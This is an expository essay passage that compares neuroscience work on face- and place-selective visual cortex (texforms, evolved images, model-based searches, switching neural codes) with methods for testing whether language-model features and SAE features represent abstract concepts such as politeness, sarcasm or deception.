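All the information a network has about whose face a photograph shows comes from the pixels, but its layers can rearrange that information. Cao (2025) compared human neurons with a face-recognition network in which photographs of one person cluster together in the later layers but not in the earlier ones. A late component can therefore depend entirely on pixels and still respond similarly to very different photographs of the same person. Experiments are needed to determine how similar a particular component's responses are, and neuroscientists have studied this question closely in the brain's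 face and place areas.

### Pictures that keep the texture and lose the object

In 2018, Long, Yu and Konkle tested whether the layout of animal-preferring and object-preferring areas in the human visual cortex depends on recognising what a picture shows. Doshi and Konkle (2023) describe the 120 original pictures in *Cortical topographic motifs emerge in a self-organized map of object space*: 30 each of big animals, small animals, big objects and small objects. A texture-synthesis program turned each one into a "texform", which keeps local texture and coarse form but loses clear contours, so people can't tell what it shows. Texforms produced the same large-scale layout in the brain as the originals, both for animals versus objects and for big versus small things.

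Doshi and Konkle found the same in an artificial network. They arranged the features of a late layer on a grid of 400 units, so that neighbouring units responded to similar things, and measured each unit's preference for animals or objects. Preferences measured with texforms correlated at 0.93 across the grid with those measured with the original images. The correlation was 0.85 for preferences between big and small things. These correlations compare the pattern of preferences, not their strength, so texforms could still produce weaker responses.

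The face and place areas show the effect too. In *Self-supervised learning yields representational signatures of category-selective cortex*, Janini and Cichy (2026) scanned 32 people and found that the face area responded more to texforms of animals than of objects, while the place area responded more to texforms of big objects.

These areas may still respond to animals and not only to texture, because texforms don't fully remove the concept. Kramer, Chen and colleagues (2023) report in *Contributions of early and mid-level visual cortex to high-level object categorization* that people can sort texforms into animals and objects even though they can't identify them. An area that represented "animal" abstractly, and inferred it from whatever evidence was available, might therefore respond to texforms too. The experiment shows that the layout doesn't depend on knowing that a picture shows a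 ladybird, but the layout could still reflect the concept of an animal. Texforms also preserve both texture and coarse form, which Long and Konkle (2018) treat as separate possible explanations in *The role of textural statistics vs. outer contours*.

A cow-shaped mug is a sharper test because it looks like an animal but obviously isn't one. Bracci (2019) reports an fMRI experiment with animals, ordinary objects and objects that look like animals. Activity patterns in the visual cortex grouped the cow mug with the cow, while people's judgments and deep neural networks mostly grouped it with the ordinary mug. On this test, the networks' representations were more abstract than those in the visual cortex, although people's judgments show that the brain as a whole can also tell the cow mug from an animal.

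### Face cells that respond to objects

Macaques have clusters of "face cells", neurons that respond more to faces than to other things. For *The neural code for "face cells" is not face-specific*, Vinken, Prince and colleagues recorded responses in and around these clusters to hundreds of objects that were not faces. A cell's graded responses to these objects predicted how strongly it preferred faces. If the cells only signalled whether a face was present, their responses to a clock or a pear would not predict this preference. Colour and simple shape did not explain the relationship, but according to Doshi and Konkle's summary, features from networks trained to recognise objects in general did.

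A group including Ponce, Livingstone and Kreiman (2022) looked for the images that face neurons respond to most. Their algorithm, XDream, generates images and repeatedly alters them to raise a neuron's activity, without requiring them to look like anything real. These images strongly activated face neurons, but people rated them low in "faceness". The researchers conclude that the neurons are tuned to visual features rather than to faces as a meaningful category.

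The equivalent for a language model would be to search for the token sequence that most activates a deception feature. That sequence might well be gibberish. This would disprove the claim that only deception can activate the feature, but it would be weak evidence of how the feature behaves on text that people write, because the model never had to handle gibberish in training.

Other recordings suggest that a list of facial features is not enough either. In *The neurons that mistook a hat for a face*, Arcaro, Ponce and Livingstone found that face-selective neurons also respond to the part of a picture where a face ought to be, such as above a body, even if something else is there. One could call the body another cue, or one could equally say that the neurons signal a probable face, as a reader infers a lie from the situation rather than from the liar's words. The two descriptions are compatible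 if any evidence for a face counts as a cue.

### Searching millions of pictures for a counterexample

If the face area represents faces, no other kind of picture should activate it more than faces do. Researchers can't show someone in a scanner millions of pictures to check this, so Ratan Murty, Bashivan and colleagues (2021) built models to predict the responses (*Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity*). They scanned four people for about ten hours each, showing them each of 185 pictures at least 20 times. They then predicted the average responses of the face, place and body areas from a weighted sum of features in an object-recognition network. For new pictures and a new person, the predictions correlated with the measured responses at about 0.82.

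They ran 3,450,194 photographs through these models and inspected the 5,000 with the highest predicted response for each area. Every one belonged to the expected category. All 200 pictures they sampled from the top 100,000 did too, which puts the share of exceptions in that group at no more than about 1.5%. After they removed two photograph collections, one entirely of faces and one entirely of places, they still found only faces at the top for the face area and only places for the place area.

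The researchers also checked that the method could produce a different result. They repeated the whole procedure on units in an artificial network, AlexNet, that had responded more to faces than to bodies, scenes and objects in a localizer. This time, 85% of the top pictures were not faces. The units the localizer found in AlexNet were evidently much less selective than those found in the brain, which is a good reason to run a broad search on any component found with a small contrast.

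The search has two limits. First, it tested only the models' predictions. It found no counterexamples, so the researchers had none to show people in the scanner. Ratan Murty and colleagues note that such networks transfer poorly to line drawings and can be fooled by adversarial images, which are altered for that purpose. Second, the search used photographs, and real objects rarely have the full set of features that faces have. A detector for a rich combination of those features would therefore also rank faces highest. XDream's evolved images lie outside the range of such photographs, which may be why the two studies seem to disagree.

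The models' accuracy also somewhat supports the view that features matter more than categories. Among pictures from an area's own category, the models' predictions correlated with the area's responses at 0.50, compared with 0.17 for predictions by professors who had published on these areas. Ratings by members of the public of how well each picture represented the category correlated at 0.03. The face area responds more to some faces than to others, and how typical a face seems to people explains almost none of the difference.

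In language models, a researcher can search for look-alikes directly by running the component on millions of real passages, provided the passages are varied enough to contain some.

### Learning to detect faces without seeing any

Khosla and Wehbe (2026), in *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters with strong selectivity*, trained networks from random weights to predict brain responses to photographs, without labels for what the photographs showed. To find out what each simulated voxel detected, they compared the part of a picture that activated it with the parts that people had labelled as heads, signs, windows and so on. They scored each comparison by dividing the area where the two regions overlapped by the total area the regions covered, and counted any score above 0.04 as a match. In the model of the face area, "head" was the best match, with a median score of about 0.13.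 Networks with random weights mostly matched things like sky and grass.

Khosla and Wehbe then retrained the model on pictures without people. The median for "head" fell to about 0.08, but 1,935 simulated voxels still matched "head" best, compared with 2,192 before. Removing pictures of animals as well made little difference. The face area's responses to pictures without people therefore contain enough information to reconstruct a detector for heads, which fits what Vinken and colleagues found in single cells. Khosla and Wehbe conclude that the area responds to general patterns typical of faces.

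Only the network was deprived of faces, however. The people in the scanner had seen faces all their lives, which may have shaped how their brains responded to everything else. The result shows that the face area's responses to faces and to other things follow related rules, but not how the area came to have those rules.

Janini and Cichy took eight networks trained on unlabelled photographs, without any brain data, and selected units that responded more to faces than to objects or scenes. In the final stage of every network, these units kept their preference in two further sets of pictures. In earlier layers and in an untrained network, the apparent preference didn't carry over, so testing with a single set of pictures would have produced false positives. Across 40 kinds of picture, the average responses of the units and the human face area correlated at 0.73, or 0.59 without the faces.

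The table shows where the two agreed and where they differed.

| Compared with ordinary objects | Human face area | Face units in eight networks |
|---|---|---|
| Animal faces | Higher | Higher |
| Objects that look like faces | Higher | Higher |
| Cartoon faces | Higher | Higher in one, lower in four |
| Eyes alone | Higher | Higher in four, lower in three |

The brain area and the network units both respond to faces across some changes in surface form, though the brain area does so across more of them. It would therefore be odd to say that only the brain area represents faces, or that neither does.

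### A code that switches after 100 milliseconds

Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, tested directly whether face cells treat faces and objects in the same way. They recorded from two face-selective patches in macaques that looked at 1,525 faces and 1,392 objects. For each cell they fitted

r = **c** · **f**,

where r is the cell's response, **f** lists a picture's features in an object-recognition network, and **c** gives the weight of each feature. These weights define a direction that neuroscientists call the cell's preferred axis. If face cells simply add up general features, the axis fitted to objects should match the axis fitted to faces. It hardly did. In one patch, the weights on the two main dimensions of the feature space correlated at 0.16 and −0.07.

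Between 50 and 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared, the axes for faces and objects agreed, and both pointed towards faces. After that, the axis for faces reversed in 62% of the cells in one patch and 57% in the other, and the cells began to respond to finer differences between faces. The axis for objects stayed the same. Shi and colleagues ran the same analysis on units in an artificial network, which have only one axis by construction. The two estimated axes did correlate there, so the method itself doesn't create the mismatch.

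The most likely explanation is that the cells first detect a face from general features and then switch to a face-specific code. Averaging over the whole response mixes the two codes. A component in a language model can also change its role, as GPT-2's sentiment direction did between early and late layers, so a supposed concept is worth checking at several layers and token positions.

### Cues, categories and degrees

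On a cue-based view, the face area responds to visual features that happen to be common in faces, and "face area" is a convenient name for it. This predicts that the area's responses to objects will depend on the same features, and that an artificial image with the right features can activate it without looking like a face. Both predictions hold up well. On a category-based view, the area's function is to process faces, whatever features it uses to find them. This predicts that faces will activate the area most in a broad search of real pictures, and that some processing will apply only to faces. The search by Ratan Murty and colleagues and the switch found by Shi and colleagues support those predictions.

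The two views seem less opposed once we specify which pictures each one covers. We can't use a category effect that remains after matching cues to choose between them, because an unmatched cue could always explain it. On a graded view, a component is abstract only relative to a specified set of changes and look-alikes. The definition of a concept representation given at the start already reflects this view. The argument for it has five steps.

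1. In a fixed network, the tokens up to a given position determine a component's activation there. Depending on surface form is therefore no defect.
2. For any finite set of texts, some rule about surface form reproduces the component's responses, if only by listing the texts. So no experiment can show that every such rule fails.
3. A rule that someone states in advance, such as "active on the word 'wait'", makes predictions about new texts, and these can fail.
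4. A claim that a component is abstract can therefore be tested only against particular rules, with texts on which the concept and the rule disagree.
5. If one component handles every change and look-alike that another handles, and more besides, it is the more abstract of the two.

The general objection goes wrong at its second step. If "a combination of cues" can mean any rule, the claim that a component detects a combination of cues fits every possible result and predicts nothing. If the phrase means a short list of cues fixed beforehand, the claim is a good hypothesis and often turns out to be true.

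The fourth step is easier to attack because the researcher chooses the changes and the look-alikes, and may choose easy ones. The problem can be expressed with a margin, which is the component's lowest average response across the forms of the concept minus its highest average response across the look-alikes. Suppose a deception feature averages 8 on lies in English, 6 on lies in Finnish and 5 on lies in dialogue, but also 2 on sincere mistakes and 3 on dictionary entries for "lie". The margin is 5 − 3 = 2. Adding another form or look-alike can shrink this margin but never increase it. A margin means little without the list of forms and look-alikes used to compute it, and someone other than the person making the claim should add to that list.

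The fifth step gives only a partial ranking. A feature that detects lies in ten languages but only in plain statements is neither more nor less abstract than one that detects them in every kind of English text. This may not satisfy someone who wants to know which one "really" represents deception. In practice, though, a feature used for monitoring has to work on the texts being monitored, and the graded view describes which kinds of text each feature works on.

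The list of look-alikes also depends on what the label means. An electrical socket that looks like a face is a look-alike if the concept is "face of a person or animal", but a genuine example if the concept is "face-like arrangement".

### Four hard cases

Base64 text, Python errors, politeness and sarcasm depend on form to very different degrees. For each concept, the table lists changes a good component should ignore, look-alikes it should reject, and a test that would be unfair because it removes the concept.

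| Label | Should ignore | Should reject | Unfair test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base64 text | What the text encodes, its length, line breaks | Hexadecimal codes, product keys | Decoding it into English |
| Python error message | The type of error, the program | Java error messages, an essay on "ValueError" | Describing the error in a sentence |
| Python code that will fail | Variable names, the kind of bug | Nearly identical code that works | Fixing the bug |
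| Politeness | Which polite phrases appear, the language | "Please" as a verb, "Will you please shut up" | Removing everything polite |
| Sarcasm | The topic, the wording | The same remark made sincerely | Showing the remark without its context |

*Base64* is a way of writing data with 64 characters, mostly letters and digits. It turns "Hello" into "SGVsbG8=". Base64 is defined by its form, so a component that responds only to long strings of mixed letters and digits may deserve to be called a base64 detector. Form doesn't settle every case, though. The word "wait" is valid base64 and decodes to three bytes, but nobody would call it encoded data when it appears in a sentence. A component that responds to base64 but not to product keys has learned something more specific than "a jumble of characters". It is accurate to call this component a surface-form detector, and doing so is not a criticism.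 It would be wrong to call it a detector for hidden messages, because that kind of detector would also have to respond to ciphers.

*Python errors* can mean either error messages or code that will fail. An error message has a fixed layout, usually opening with the word "Traceback", and that layout is part of what makes it an error message. Code that will fail has no distinctive layout. For example, `int("7")` works but `int("seven")` fails, and `[4, 5, 6][2]` works but `[4, 5, 6][3]` fails. A component that separates many such pairs can't be relying on one token, because the digit 3 is harmless in most programs. If a feature is labelled "Python errors" based on the examples that activate it most strongly, it could be detecting either concept, since tutorials and forum posts often show faulty code together with the message it produces.

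*Politeness* depends on conventional forms, but no single form is necessary. English speakers often use "please". Finnish speakers tend to use the conditional, as in "Voisitko avata ikkunan?" ("Could you open the window?"). As with sentiment words, adding "please" to a request adds some of the concept, so a good politeness feature should respond. It should respond much less when the word appears in "The results please the committee". A researcher could also replace one polite form at a time with another, which changes each cue while keeping the request polite.

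*Sarcasm* is at the other extreme, because the same words can be sincere or sarcastic.

- "The train was on time. 'Great service,' she said."
- "The train was three hours late. 'Great service,' she said."
- "The train was three hours late, but the staff found everyone a hotel. 'Great service,' she said."

If the component's activation on "Great service" is high only in the second text, the remark's own words can't explain it. The third text also rules out a simple combination of cues, in which praise follows a complaint. No component can distinguish two people who send the same message in the same context when only one of them means it.

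Each planned change therefore needs the blind ratings described earlier. If readers no longer apply the label after a change, a drop in activation is evidence that the component represents the concept.

### When only the population passes

A model might represent politeness without having any single component that passes these tests. *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* describes a precedent in face cells, where each cell computes one weighted sum of a face's features and only the population as a whole captures the face. Suppose a face has just two features, with values (2, 3) for one person and (4, 1) for another. A cell that adds the features gives 5 for both people, so its output doesn't distinguish them. A second cell that subtracts the second feature from the first gives −1 and 3. Both features can be calculated from the two cells' outputs together, but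 not from either output alone.

Comparing whole patterns of activity can reveal differences that measures of single cells miss. *Representational geometry*, for example, reports that population patterns distinguished early visual areas more clearly than measures of single-cell selectivity did.

A population can also cancel out cues that dominate its members. Suppose each of 100 features has the activation

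0.5c + 2kᵢ,

where c is 1 if the text has the concept and 0 if it doesn't, and kᵢ is +1 or −1 depending on whether the text contains a cue that matters only to feature i. For any one feature, the cue changes the activation by 4 and the concept changes it by 0.5, so the feature would fail almost any test. If the cues vary independently, the average of all 100 features still changes by 0.5 with the concept, while the cues contribute a standard deviation of only 2/√100 = 0.2. The d′ rises from 0.25 to 2.5. If all the features share the same cue, averaging removes none of it.

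This possibility limits what anyone can infer when single features fail, but it also makes it easier to mistake a collection of surface detectors for a concept. A hundred detectors for a hundred polite phrases would separate polite requests from rude ones very well, and a probe on enough components can nearly always find such a combination. To guard against this, the test should hold out whole cues, not just individual texts. For example, one could train the probe on politeness expressed through "please", "thank you" and "would you mind", then test it on requests that are polite only through the conditional or an apology. If it still works, the components together carry something that the different phrases have in common. The probe must also pass the look-alike tests, with its weights and threshold fixed beforehand.

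### Counting features that no surface rule explains

Wang and colleagues tried to count the semantic features in SAEs trained on chunks of text. They drew 1,000 features at random from each SAE's 65,536 and had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, judge each feature from ten passages that strongly activated it. The passages came from different documents, and the model wasn't told which SAE the feature belonged to. A feature counted as semantic if one meaning or function explained at least six of the ten passages and no single surface rule could explain the pattern. Surface rules included exact words, fixed phrases, names, punctuation, markup and the spelling of programming commands.

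| SAE | Features that passed, of 1,000 | Approximate 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, one token at a time | 172 | 15% to 20% |
| Trained to reconstruct the average of a chunk | 348 | 32% to 38% |

SAEs that were also trained to predict a neighbouring chunk scored between 29.5% and 34.4% at three further settings. Random sampling is a strength of this design because most published examples are features that someone found interesting.

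The rubric rejects a feature only if a *single* surface rule is enough to explain it, so a feature that responds to "please", "thank you" or "would you mind" could pass as politeness. Similarly, a volcano feature might respond to "lava", "magma" and "eruption", which no single rule covers but a word-count classifier would easily detect. The rubric is also lenient because a meaning has to explain only six passages, while a surface rule has to explain eight. Averaging over a chunk should favour topics, so some of the chunk-level SAEs' advantage may come from features like the volcano one.

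In other cases the rubric is too strict. Names count as surface rules, so the judge could reject the Golden Gate Bridge feature if all ten passages were in English and named the bridge, even though that feature also responds to photographs and other languages. The judge would probably also reject a perfect base64 feature. It can't detect either kind of mistake, because ten passages that activate a feature can't show what the feature ignores.

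The judge's own errors matter too. Suppose it recognises a share h of truly semantic features and wrongly passes a share f of the others. If a share p of the features are semantic, the share that passes is

ph + (1 − p)f.

With h = 0.9 and f = 0.1, the true shares would be about 9% for the ordinary SAE and 31% for the chunk-level one. If f were as high as 0.17, the ordinary SAE might contain hardly any semantic features. A larger sample would narrow the intervals but wouldn't reduce the judge's errors. The comparison between the SAEs also assumes that the judge makes the same errors on both, and a judge that readily counts a shared topic as shared meaning would favour the chunk-level features.

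Researchers could estimate these error rates with little extra work. They could mix in sets of ten random passages, as the BERT study did for its human annotators, and count any concept the judge finds in those sets as a false positive. They could also add known single-token features, which should fail, and have people judge a hundred of the same features blind. For each feature that passes, they could ask the judge to write the best surface rule it can find, allowing several cues joined by "or". They could then run the feature on new passages where that rule and the supposed concept predict different results.
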